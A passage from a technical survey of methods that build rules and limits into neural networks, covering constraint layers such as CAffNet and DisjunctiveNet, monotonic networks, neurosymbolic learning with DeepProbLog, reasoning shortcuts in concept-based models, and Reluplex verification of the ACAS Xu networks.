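Many limits depend on the situation. For example, a robot has to approach an obstacle more slowly when it is close than when it is far away. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer for any number of linear limits whose coefficients a and b can vary with the input.

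Several limits are harder to enforce than one because projecting onto one limit can break another. Suppose the first motor is hot, so the outputs must satisfy y₁ ≤ 0.5 as well as the first limit, y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. Projecting (0.8, 0.6) onto the first limit gives (0.6, 0.4), which breaks the second, while projecting it onto the second gives (0.5, 0.6), which breaks the first. CAffNet also tries combinations of limits, and requiring both to hold with equality gives (0.5, 0.5). The layer discards candidates that break any limit and returns the remaining one closest to the original output.

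A second network can move a candidate along the boundary. If the only limit is on the total, it might change (0.6, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.3), which uses the same power but may suit the task better. Zhao and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies every limit, as long as each input has at least one admissible output.

The computation grows with the number of combinations, which can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for m limits. In one experiment, the network had to solve optimisation problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. If each equation counts as two inequalities, the layer has 1,023 combinations to consider. On 1,000 test problems it took 1,298 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 for a plain network and about 25,700 for a conventional solver. It broke no limits, and its average objective was −0.343, close to the solver's −0.349 (lower is better). The plain network broke the equations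 on every problem. A version of CAffNet built on a transformer network also broke no limits, but its objective was −0.158, slightly worse than the plain network's.

In another experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal past three obstacles. With CAffNet, the robot broke no limits and arrived near the goal, while with a network trained with a penalty, it broke 2.6% of the limits and hit obstacles. CAffNet's combined score for distance from the goal and control effort, where lower is better, was about twice as high, probably in part because a safe route takes longer.

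When Zhao and colleagues added the projection only after training, the robot stopped near an obstacle and never reached the goal. On the Warcraft maps, adding CASPER after training worked almost as well as training with it. The results differ because each of the robot's actions determines its next position, so a correction that is harmless for a single prediction can hold the robot in place if the network keeps steering towards the obstacle.

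### DisjunctiveNet: either-or limits

Some rules offer a choice, such as "on a hot day, run the chiller at 45% or more, or the fan at 75% or more". *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) handles such rules, including ones that apply only to certain inputs.

In Pal and Li's simplest example, an output between 0 and 10 must be at most 3 or at least 7, and the network predicts 4.5. Linear programming, a fast method for optimising under linear limits, can't handle a gap in the allowed range. Filling the gap would make it usable but would also allow 4.5. Before filling the gap, they therefore add a second coordinate, η, for the distance from the prediction. The points closest to the prediction in the two ranges become (3, 1.5) and (7, 2.5). On the straight line between them, the point at 4.5 has η = 1.875, which is higher than the 1.5 at 3. The program minimises η, so it returns 3.

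Pal and Li prove that the answer satisfies every rule exactly, provided that the rules can all hold at once and the solver returns a corner of the filled region. The second condition matters when answers tie. For a prediction of 5, both 3 and 7 are at distance 2, and so is every point on the line between them. A solver that stops partway along the line could return 5, which breaks the rule.

With either-or limits, projection also loses its usual advantage, because it can move a prediction further from the right answer. If the right answer is 7, moving the prediction from 4.5 to 3 increases the error from 2.5 to 4.

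With several rules, the exact method has to handle every combination of choices. In a stress test with ten active rules and two choices for each, it took 0.92 seconds per input. A faster version that fills the gaps for each rule separately took 0.008 seconds, but it has no general guarantee. On a simulated cooling system, where fewer rules applied at once, the exact method took 0.0286 seconds per input and satisfied all the rules. It also predicted more accurately than a plain network or one trained with a penalty, especially in hotter and busier conditions than in training.

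The second test was to predict a blood cell's type from the activity of its genes. Biologists know marker genes that indicate certain types, and the rules required at least one of those types to receive a sufficiently high probability. The table gives averages over three runs. Macro-F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and weights every cell type equally.

| Method | 12 training cells: F1 | Compliance | 23 cells: F1 | Compliance | 469 cells: F1 | Compliance |
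|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.23 | 10.5% | 0.30 | 24.2% | 0.71 | 74.2% |
| Penalty | 0.34 | 4.6% | 0.32 | 5.2% | 0.68 | 59.5% |
| DisjunctiveNet, exact method | 0.33 | 90.8% | 0.40 | 95.1% | 0.67 | 88.2% |
| Rules without a network | 0.16 | 98.0% | 0.16 | 98.0% | 0.17 | 98.0% |

The rules helped when there were few examples and slightly reduced the score when there were more. However, the evidence that the guarantee affects accuracy is weak. With 12 cells, scores varied by about 0.1 between runs, and the penalty did equally well while almost never satisfying the rules. Compliance was also lower than the theorem guarantees. Pal and Li report 100% in a figure caption but 88% to 95% in their detailed tables, even though they left out cells whose rules contradicted each other.

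### Building a limit into the coordinates

A generator of artificial taxi records should never place a drop-off before its pick-up. One way to ensure this is to move any early drop-off to the pick-up time, which is called clamping, but the corrected record then describes a trip that took no time.

Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, avoid this by changing what the network generates. It outputs a pick-up time a and an unrestricted number z, and a formula computes the drop-off as

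b = a + ln(1 + eᶻ).

The added term is always positive (0.31 for z = −1 and 2.13 for z = 2, for example), so every value of z gives a valid trip. The network can learn realistic durations by learning which values of z to produce. Equations work similarly. If a flight's departure time is its scheduled time plus its delay, the network generates the scheduled time and the delay, and the program adds them.

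The difference matters most when the gap between two quantities is small compared with the quantities themselves. If pick-ups are spread evenly over a month and durations vary by about ten minutes, the pick-up times vary over 1,000 times as much as the durations. The generator is trained to produce records that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and at this scale the second network can hardly detect a wrong duration. In the new coordinates, z has an ordinary size, so errors in it are easy to detect.

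Upreti and Belle compared the gaps in real and generated data using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. On four datasets of molecules, chemical reactions and taxi trips, the distances were 0.57 to 1.00 with clamping during training and 0.04 to 0.10 with the new coordinates. Both methods produced only valid records, and the usual checks on each column did not reveal the mismatch in the gaps under clamping.

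The proof of validity covers any set of linear limits that can all hold at once. At run time the method adds little more than a formula per variable, but it can't yet handle curved or either-or limits. It also does badly when a gap often has exactly the same value, because the formula spreads that value out. On five of six standard datasets, using the new coordinates for every variable did worse than clamping. A hybrid that chooses between the two for each variable after a short trial run beat clamping on three of the datasets and tied on the other three.

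### Trends that can only go one way

The same device can enforce a trend. In a monotonic network, the output never falls when a chosen input rises. The effect of an input on the output is a sum over all paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its activation functions. If the activation functions never decrease and no weight on these paths is negative, no path can contribute a negative effect. To keep a weight positive, a program can store a number v and use eᵛ as the weight, which is positive whatever value of v training produces.

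For example, let s be a severity score from 0 to 1, and let a tiny network compute h = σ(2s − 1) and then the risk σ(3h − 2). The weights 2 and 3 are positive, so the risk can only rise with s, in this case from 0.23 to 0.55. The biases −1 and −2 can have any sign because they don't multiply an input. If another input has no known trend, its weights into the first layer can also have any sign. If a factor should lower the risk, the designer reverses the sign of that input.

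The trend holds for every input, including values outside the training data. But positive weights can restrict the network more than intended. With the common activation function max(0, z), the sum computed by the last neuron can bend only upwards, so a network that outputs this sum can't represent a risk that rises quickly and then levels off. The logistic function avoids this restriction.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

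A well-known medical example shows both the appeal and the limits of imposing a trend. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the patient who died as riskier 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

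Another model in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data showed this pattern because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment brought their death rate below the average. A hospital that sent them home on this prediction would have withdrawn the care that had made them look safe. The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural network because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the network might contain.

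A monotonic network with asthma as a risk factor would not have learned that rule, but it would not have learned how dangerous asthma is either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of 1,000 patients with asthma died and 11% of 9,000 others. If asthma is the only input and its weight can't be negative, the best fit sets the weight to zero and predicts the average risk of 10.4% for everyone, so the model still doesn't identify patients with asthma as needing more care. The constraint gives only the direction of the effect, so its size has to come from doctors or from data on patients who did not receive intensive care.

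The false pattern can also return through other inputs. If the records include inhaler prescriptions, the network can use them to identify patients with asthma and predict a lower risk for them, unless the designer restricts that input too. Caruana and colleagues instead used a model that mostly adds up a separate curve for each factor, so a doctor can see the asthma effect and delete or redraw it.

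Imposing the expected trend corrects the model only for some uses of its predictions. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know each patient's risk without intensive care, so the lower figure for asthma is dangerously wrong. If the hospital instead wants to estimate how many patients will die under its current practice, which includes that care, the lower figure is correct and the constraint would hide it.

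Sometimes the expected trend is false. Suppose death rates are 20% at a body temperature of 35 °C, 5% at 37 °C and 15% at 40 °C, with equally many patients in each group. A model whose risk can only rise with temperature fits these data best with 12.5%, 12.5% and 15%, so it greatly understates the danger of a low temperature. Testing on new patients from the same hospitals would reveal the loss of accuracy. But the same test would also show a loss of accuracy from the constraint in the asthma case, because the new patients with asthma would also have received intensive care. To tell the two cases apart, the designer has to know how the hospitals treated the patients in the data.

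## Reasoning over learned concepts, and right answers for wrong reasons

The methods described so far normally need someone to label each dashcam image with whether it shows a pedestrian, whether the light is red and whether the car should stop. Recording whether the driver stopped is easy, but an annotator has to label pedestrians and lights in every image. One family of models therefore learns only from the final label, which here is whether the car should stop. A network predicts the concepts, such as pedestrians and red lights, a fixed program applies the rules to them, and training compares only the program's answer with the label.

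In a survey covering these models, Marconato and colleagues call the network the concept extractor and the program the inference layer. In one of their examples, the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the inference layer gives "stop" a probability of 0.92.

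### DeepProbLog and the sum of two digits

The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. In simplified form, it computes the probability of a label y for an input x as

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x),

where the sum runs over all combinations of concepts c from which the label y follows. (This assumes that the rules give exactly one label for each combination. Otherwise, the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.) The semantic loss uses the same kind of sum, and DeepProbLog also compiles it into a circuit.

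The standard test is to add two handwritten digits. Each training example has two images and their sum, but no label for each digit. Suppose the network gives the first image probabilities of 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9, and the second image 0.5 for 5, 0.3 for 0 and 0.2 for 6.

| Sum | Digit pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 + 0 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 4 + 5 or 9 + 0 | 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42 |
| 10 | 4 + 6 | 0.12 |
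| 14 | 9 + 5 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 9 + 6 | 0.08 |

If the correct sum is 9, the loss is −ln 0.42, or 0.87. The pair 4 + 5 contributes 0.30 of the 0.42, or 71%. The gradient pushes the probability of "4" for the first image from 0.60 towards 0.71, that of "5" for the second image from 0.50 towards 0.71, and that of "6" towards zero. The network can therefore learn to recognise digits from sums alone. But training strengthens whichever pair with the correct sum already has the highest probability. If that pair had been 9 and 0, the same label would have reinforced it.

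Two digits have 100 possible combinations and ten digits have 10 billion, so summing over them exactly can take too long, even with a compiled circuit. The systems Scallop and A-NeSI approximate this sum to handle larger problems, which makes their probabilities and gradients inexact. For example, a program that kept only the most probable pair of digits for each total would give 9 a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.42 and would ignore 9 + 0.

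Unlike the semantic loss, DeepProbLog keeps the rules in use after training, so a label that contradicts them has probability zero.

### Working back from the label

Abductive learning goes in the opposite direction, from the label to the concepts, and is named after abduction, which means inferring an explanation from an outcome. For each training example, the program takes the network's most probable concepts, finds the combination closest to them that would give the correct label, and trains the network as if an annotator had supplied that combination.

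In the example above, the most probable digits are 4 and 5. If the correct sum is 14, the only way to reach it by changing one digit is 9 + 5, so the program trains the network to read the first image as a 9. If the correct sum is 10, 5 + 5 and 4 + 6 are each one change away. The program then picks between them using the distance measure its designer chose, and if it picks the wrong pair, it trains the network on the wrong digits.

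Abductive learning does not need to pass gradients through the rules, so it can use an ordinary reasoning program instead of a fuzzy or probabilistic version of the logic. It also avoids summing over all combinations. Marconato and colleagues note that it tends to get stuck in poor solutions more easily than the probabilistic methods.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

DeepProbLog and abductive learning both accept any concepts that lead to the right label. This makes them vulnerable to reasoning shortcuts, in which the label is correct but the concepts used to derive it don't have their intended meanings.

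Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. There are ten ways to read the first pair and six ways to read the second, so 60 readings of the four digits fit the data. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct one, because the sum of two fives determines how the network must read a 5, and the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

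More examples don't help with the stopping rule. There are four possible situations: a pedestrian only, a red light only, both, or neither. Suppose a network always reads a given situation the same way, though not necessarily correctly. It must read "neither" correctly, because no other reading lets the car go, but it can read each of the other three as any of those three without changing the label. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to read the four situations, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts. The table shows the intended one and two of the shortcuts.

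| True situation | Intended reading | "Everything is a red light" | "Swapped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian only | red light only | red light only |
| Red light only | red light only | red light only | pedestrian only |
| Both | both | red light only | both |
| Neither | neither | neither | neither |

All 27 readings give the correct label in every situation, so no number of correctly labelled images can distinguish between them. In general, a label shared by M combinations of concepts multiplies the number of readings by M^M.

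Labeling the concepts does help. If annotators mark the concepts in images that show only a pedestrian, and the network learns to match those labels, that row of the table is fixed and 3 × 3 = 9 readings remain. Marking a second of the three "stop" situations leaves 3 readings, and marking all three leaves only the intended one.

### An ambulance at a red light

A shortcut that is harmless under the stopping rule can become dangerous under a new rule. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that is allowed to pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian on the road.

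Suppose the ambulance uses the network that classifies everything as a red light, and that this network also detects emergencies correctly. When the ambulance approaches a pedestrian during an emergency, the network outputs a red light, no pedestrian and an emergency. The inference layer correctly applies the new rule to these concepts and lets the ambulance drive on.

Of the 27 readings that were perfect under the old rule, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another eight would only make it stop unnecessarily at a red light. The remaining four always give the right decision. They differ only in whether the network reports a red light when a pedestrian is present, and in that case the ambulance has to stop anyway.

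The concepts also serve as explanations, and a shortcut makes those explanations misleading. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights may report that it stopped for a red light.

### Four causes

The number of shortcuts for a given task can be written as

Σ 1[α(g) gives the same label as g, for every g in the training data] − 1.

Here g is a true combination of concepts, α is a way of reading such combinations, and the sum runs over all readings the network can learn. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the intended reading. Marconato and colleagues derive four causes of shortcuts from this formula: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the loss and the family of networks. Changing any one of them in the stopping example changes the number of readings.

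| Cause | Change to the stopping example | Readings left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original task | 27 |
| Rules | Training also includes emergencies and the ambulance rule | 4 |
| Data coverage | No training image shows both a pedestrian and a red light | 36 |
| Loss | A penalty requires a different reading for each situation | 6 |
| Network family | Each predicted concept can depend on only one true concept | 2 |

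Of these changes, only the gap in the data makes the problem worse. If no training example contains both a pedestrian and a red light, the network can interpret that situation in any of four ways, including "neither", which would make the car drive on. Restricting the network family leaves the intended reading and the swapped one.

Another way to change the rules is to add a constraint that ties the concepts to something else, such as the traffic-light rule ¬(R ∧ G). If a pedestrian is crossing in front of a green light and the network mistakes the pedestrian for a red light, it outputs both red and green, which breaks the constraint. This works only if the training data includes such images and the network recognises green lights. Some tasks also have no further rule to add, such as digit addition, where the rules of arithmetic are already complete.

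### When labels are enough

The count above covers only networks that always give all the probability to one reading. A network can also split it, for example by giving "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 0.5 each. Whether this raises the loss depends on the labels. If a network splits its probability evenly between the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), neither the sum 1 nor the sum 2 can get a probability above 0.5, so the loss rises. If it splits its probability between two readings that both mean "stop", the loss stays the same.

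A theorem in the survey by Marconato and colleagues assumes that each image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the inference layer penalises hedging between different labels, as DeepProbLog does. Under these assumptions, if the count of shortcuts is zero, any network that fits the labels perfectly has also learned the right concepts. But if several readings fit, a network can have zero label loss and an arbitrarily high concept loss, even with infinite data.

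A separate result covers tasks in which the same network reads each input separately, as in digit addition. To determine whether training on labels can recover the input values, it is enough to check the cases where all inputs have the same value. Two equal digits give the sums 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, all different, so training on labels can recover the digits. If the label is instead "exactly one of the two bits is 1", then 0, 0 and 1, 1 give the same label, and a network can swap 0 and 1 and still predict every label correctly.

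This result also gives a number of training examples sufficient to keep the concept error below ε. Ignoring logarithmic terms, that number grows like 1/ε^k, so cutting the permitted error to a tenth multiplies it by about 100 for two digits (k = 2) and 100,000 for five. This is an upper bound on the number needed, so fewer examples may be enough in practice.

### Checking the rules before training

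Designers would like to know whether a task has shortcuts before they collect data for it. rsbench, a collection of test tasks, includes a program called countrss that estimates how many shortcuts a task has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) instead treats the question as a problem with one unknown for each network output, and checks whether the rules allow more than one solution.

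In one example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, with each digit used once. The rules require the first and last outputs to add up to 3, and the two middle outputs to do the same. Eight assignments of digits to outputs satisfy these rules. If someone reveals that the first output means 0, the last must mean 3, and only two assignments are left. Revealing one of the middle outputs as well leaves only one.

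More generally, if there are r concept values and k + 1 assignments fit, at least log_r(k + 1) such answers are needed, rounded up. In the example, log₄ 8 = 1.5, so at least two answers are needed. In the worst case, someone has to answer for every output on which the assignments disagree.

A quick check for shortcuts is to swap the names of two concepts. If the rules still hold, the task has a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues show that a task can have a shortcut even if every such swap breaks the rules. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each output to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks the rules, but the incorrect assignments 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 still satisfy them.

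They also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of rules. But their program took less than a second on each of eight rsbench tasks, though it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. When it found shortcuts, a second program tried to remove them by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. The table shows five of the eight tasks. SDD-OIA is a second driving task, and Kandinsky, which uses images of coloured shapes, is a reduced version.

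| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each concept is used once | Outputs fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | not achieved |

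MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd are versions of digit addition that leave out many digits or pairs, and fixing one or two meanings is enough to repair them. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the program had to fix every output, so the rules did very little to determine the concepts. But the driving counts may be too high, because Takemura and colleagues based the constraints for these tasks on two to eight made-up examples, and the full training data could rule out many more assignments.

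### How well networks learn the concepts

BDD-OIA contains dashcam images labelled with the actions the car should take and 21 yes-or-no concepts that give the reasons. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured how well several methods learn such concepts on this dataset and two simpler ones from rsbench. The simpler datasets are MNIST-EvenOdd, which uses sums of digits, and Kand-Logic, which uses patterns of red, yellow and blue squares, circles and triangles.

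They trained each method in three ways. The first used no concept labels. The second pretrained the network on one labelled image per concept, plus more than 150 altered copies. The third used the labelled images as prototypes, a remedy explained below. The table shows the share of concepts each network got right.

| Method | EvenOdd: no labels | Pretraining | Prototypes | Kand-Logic: no labels | Pretraining | Prototypes |
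|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 8% | 64% | 97% | 39% | 92% | 94% |
| Semantic loss | 8% | 52% | 98% | 35% | 91% | 92% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 13% | 51% | 95% | 36% | 90% | 91% |
| CCN+ | 3% | 33% | 96% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Without concept labels, none of the four methods did much better on EvenOdd than guessing among the ten digits, which would give about 10%. Even CCN+, which guarantees compliance with the rules, got only 3% of the digits right. Providing labelled images made far more difference than changing the method. This fits the theory, because all these methods give the same label once the network is certain of its concepts, so they share the same shortcuts.

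Results on the driving data were poor. With DeepProbLog, the average F1 score for the concepts was 0.08 without concept labels and 0.05 with pretraining on 126 annotated images. Prototypes based on the same images raised the score to 0.16. Andolfi and Giunchiglia point out that this is more than double the better baseline, but the scores varied by 0.13 to 0.15, so the improvement could be due to chance.

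Their other measure, concept collapse, fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35. A high value means that the network merges many different situations into a few predictions. But a low value doesn't prove that the concepts are correct, because a network can consistently swap pedestrians and red lights without merging them.

A network with low concept scores may be using shortcuts, or it may have failed to learn. A further experiment on BDD-OIA makes shortcuts the more likely explanation. Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave an ordinary DeepProbLog network the annotated images, then added more and more images labelled only with actions. The network's concept scores fell as the data grew, as expected if the action labels were pulling it away from the annotations. The scores stayed stable when prototypes were used.

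### What the remedies cost and how well they work

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but in the worst case annotators have to cover every combination of concepts, which means more than two million combinations for 21 yes-or-no concepts. A network that handles each concept separately needs far fewer labelled combinations, because what it learns about a concept such as pedestrians in one situation carries over to others. A large pretrained model can also do the labelling, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models get even basic concepts wrong.

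**Training on several tasks at once** adds rules instead of concept labels, as the ambulance rule did above. How much this helps depends on the tasks. In the example with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, training the network to also predict whether the first digit is larger reduces the 60 possible readings to 15. Asking for the product instead of the comparison leaves four readings in this example, not one as Marconato and colleagues claim, because swapping 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both changes neither the sums nor the products. Asking for the sum, the product and the comparison together leaves only the intended reading. Each added task requires an additional label.

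**Reconstruction** needs no extra labels. A second network redraws the input from the predicted concepts, and the loss grows with the difference between the original and the redrawn image. If the first network reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the second receives the same concept for both digits and can't redraw each one correctly. This removes readings that merge concepts but not those that swap them. In the two-sum example, 36 of the 60 readings give every digit a different name and would remain.

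**Prototypes** tie each concept to a few labelled examples. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in space. The prototype for a concept is the average of the points for its labelled images, and the closer a new image is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes. If the squared distances to "pedestrian" and "red light" are 1 and 3, and these are the only options, the probability of "pedestrian" is

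e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88.

When a prediction breaks a rule, the correction in a prototype-based network depends partly on which prototypes are nearby. An ordinary network can satisfy the rule by changing any concept that helps, whatever the image looks like.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled image per concept can remove as many shortcuts as labelling every image in which the concept appears. The proof assumes that the network already places all images of a concept closest to the same prototype, even if it is the wrong one. This is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for pedestrians in traffic. Every concept also needs an example. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had none and to 0.42 when two had none.

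They also compared prototypes with three other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd: reconstruction, an entropy term that rewarded the network for using all concepts about equally often, and labels for every image of a 4 or a 9. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
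| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for all 4s and 9s | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy term and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The reconstruction result conflicts with the survey by Marconato and colleagues, which lists reconstruction as effective on tasks like digit addition. The labelling result also seems surprising, because Takemura and colleagues needed to fix only two digits to remove every shortcut from this task. Those two digits may not have been 4 and 9. More generally, the counts describe networks that fit every label perfectly, and training may never reach such a solution.

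Prototypes were the only remedy that worked with all three methods, and they needed just ten labelled images. No remedy has so far been shown to prevent shortcuts on the driving dataset, BDD-OIA. The survey reports that concept labels, prototypes, abductive learning and entropy terms all failed there, and it lists no results for reconstruction or for training on several tasks.

### Ensembles that express doubt

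If shortcuts can't be removed, it still helps to know which concepts they affect. One way to find out is to train several networks on the same labels and compare the concepts they learn. When many interpretations of the concepts fit the data, different networks are likely to learn different ones. BEARS, a method from 2024, uses an ensemble in this way to identify which of a model's concepts shortcuts may affect.

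Suppose two networks both output "stop" when there is a pedestrian, but one predicts only a pedestrian and the other only a red light. Averaging their predictions gives "stop" a probability of 1 and "pedestrian" and "red light" 0.5 each. This matches the training data, which support the decision to stop but don't determine which concept is the reason for it.

A single network with independent outputs can't represent this doubt, for the same reason it couldn't represent the traffic light hidden by glare. The diffusion model by van Krieken and colleagues is another way to represent it.

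An ensemble needs no concept labels, but it multiplies the compute needed for training. Annotators can also use it to decide which concepts to label first. Disagreement between networks that fit the task labels equally well shows that those labels don't determine the concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because all the networks may have found the same shortcut.

### When the model learns the rules too

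When no rules are supplied, a model has to learn the inference layer as well as the concepts, which leaves much more room for error. In the stopping example, if the model also learns which of the four predicted combinations mean "stop", 216 pairs of readings and rules fit every label. Only eight of them match the intended solution, even counting those that swap the names of the two concepts or use "no pedestrian" in place of "pedestrian".

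*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls the other solutions joint reasoning shortcuts. In one of its examples, a model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs consist of two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The model can replace each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. The learned concepts and rule are both simpler than the intended ones, and models in the paper's experiments also tended to learn overly simple rules. The usual remedies, even in combination, often failed to recover the intended concepts and rules.

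## What a guarantee of compliance does and does not cover

Suppose a constraint layer makes a car obey "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" on every input. That alone doesn't make the car safe around pedestrians. The conclusion needs four more premises, and each can fail while compliance stays at 100%:

1. The rule is right. A car that stops for everyone on the pavement obeys the rule but blocks the road.
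2. The rules cover the danger. The stopping rule contains nothing about cyclists, so driving into one doesn't break it.
3. The network reads the concepts correctly. If it overlooks a pedestrian, the rule doesn't require the car to stop.
4. The world responds as assumed. On ice, a car can brake in time and still slide onto the crossing.

### Wrong, conflicting and missing rules

The effect of a wrong rule depends on the method. In the frames from the KBANN example, a pedestrian stands on the pavement and the correct label is "don't stop". KBANN's training simply overwrote the rule. With a penalty, the label and the rule pull in opposite directions. If we hold the "pedestrian" output at 1 and call the probability of stopping s, training on such a frame minimises

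−ln(1 − s) − w ln s,

where w is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at s = w/(1 + w). A weight of 0.5 gives s = 0.33, so the car drives on, as the label requires. A weight of 2 gives 0.67, and the car stops. Whoever sets the weight therefore also decides, perhaps without meaning to, whether the data can overrule a wrong rule.

Data can't override a constraint layer, even when its rule is wrong. If the rule is that the car must stop whenever there is a pedestrian, and the network detects one on the pavement, the car stops regardless of the labels, unless the layer changes the detection. Training through the layer can do further damage when pedestrians aren't labelled. The layer doesn't allow "pedestrian" and "don't stop" together, so the network can make the correct label, "don't stop", probable only by lowering its output for "pedestrian". This can train it to overlook people on the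 pavement. DeepProbLog and similar systems have the same problem.

Conflicting rules are easier to notice with some methods than with others. If two rules require "stop" and "don't stop" for the same frame, no output is admissible, so the semantic loss is infinite and a Semantic Probabilistic Layer would have to divide by zero. The fuzzy product penalty gives no such warning. The truth value of both requirements together is s(1 − s), which is highest at s = 0.5, so training pushes the network towards indecision. CASPER's compiler detects rules that can never hold together, but not rules that clash only in some situations. In those situations, the layer changes one of the concepts until the rules no longer clash, as in the example of the pedestrian at a green light.

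No method detects a missing rule. When no rule covers a case, the model's output depends only on its training, and that output doesn't affect its compliance score.

### One missed pedestrian in a hundred

If a detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of 100,000 frames that each contain one, the layer makes the car stop in the other 99,000. In the 1,000 missed frames, the "if" part of the rule is false, so the car may drive on even though every output satisfies the rule.

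A car films the same person many times, but this helps only to a limited extent because whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame, such as dark clothing at night, usually hides them in the next. Ten misses in a row are therefore much more likely than the 10⁻²⁰ probability calculated by assuming independent misses at a rate of 1% per frame.

The gap arises because "if pedestrian, stop" can mean two different rules. The layer enforces a rule about outputs alone, since "pedestrian" and "stop" are both outputs of the model. The designer meant that the model should output "stop" if the *image* shows a pedestrian, which is a rule linking the input to the output. The layer could enforce that rule only if it had a perfect pedestrian detector. When the inputs are measured quantities such as distances and speeds, this difficulty disappears, and a program can sometimes prove that the model follows a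 rule linking inputs to outputs.

### Formal verification of the aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

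Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a finite number of tests can't rule out a bad answer on an untested input. Formal verification proves that a rule holds for every input in a stated range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that searches for an input that breaks the rule. If none exists, the rule holds.

The networks use the activation function max(0, z), known as ReLU, where z is the neuron's input. If we knew whether z was positive for each neuron, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the simplex algorithm handles quickly. But each network has 300 such neurons, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of positive and non-positive inputs. Reluplex postpones these choices by temporarily allowing a neuron's output to differ from max(0, z), then correcting the mismatches one at a time.

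For example, a tiny network adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the rule is that its output must stay below 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. The program tests this by looking for an x in that range that gives an output of at least 0.5.

1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons, so the program sets the first neuron's output to 0.5.
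3. That neuron's input is still 0, which contradicts max(0, z). The program raises it to 0.5.
4. The neuron's input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0.

All the values are now consistent, and x = 0.5 breaks the rule. The program didn't have to split any neuron into two cases. On larger networks it sometimes does, but known bounds often determine which case applies. For instance, if x lies between 1 and 2, the first neuron is always active. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was enough to determine the rest.

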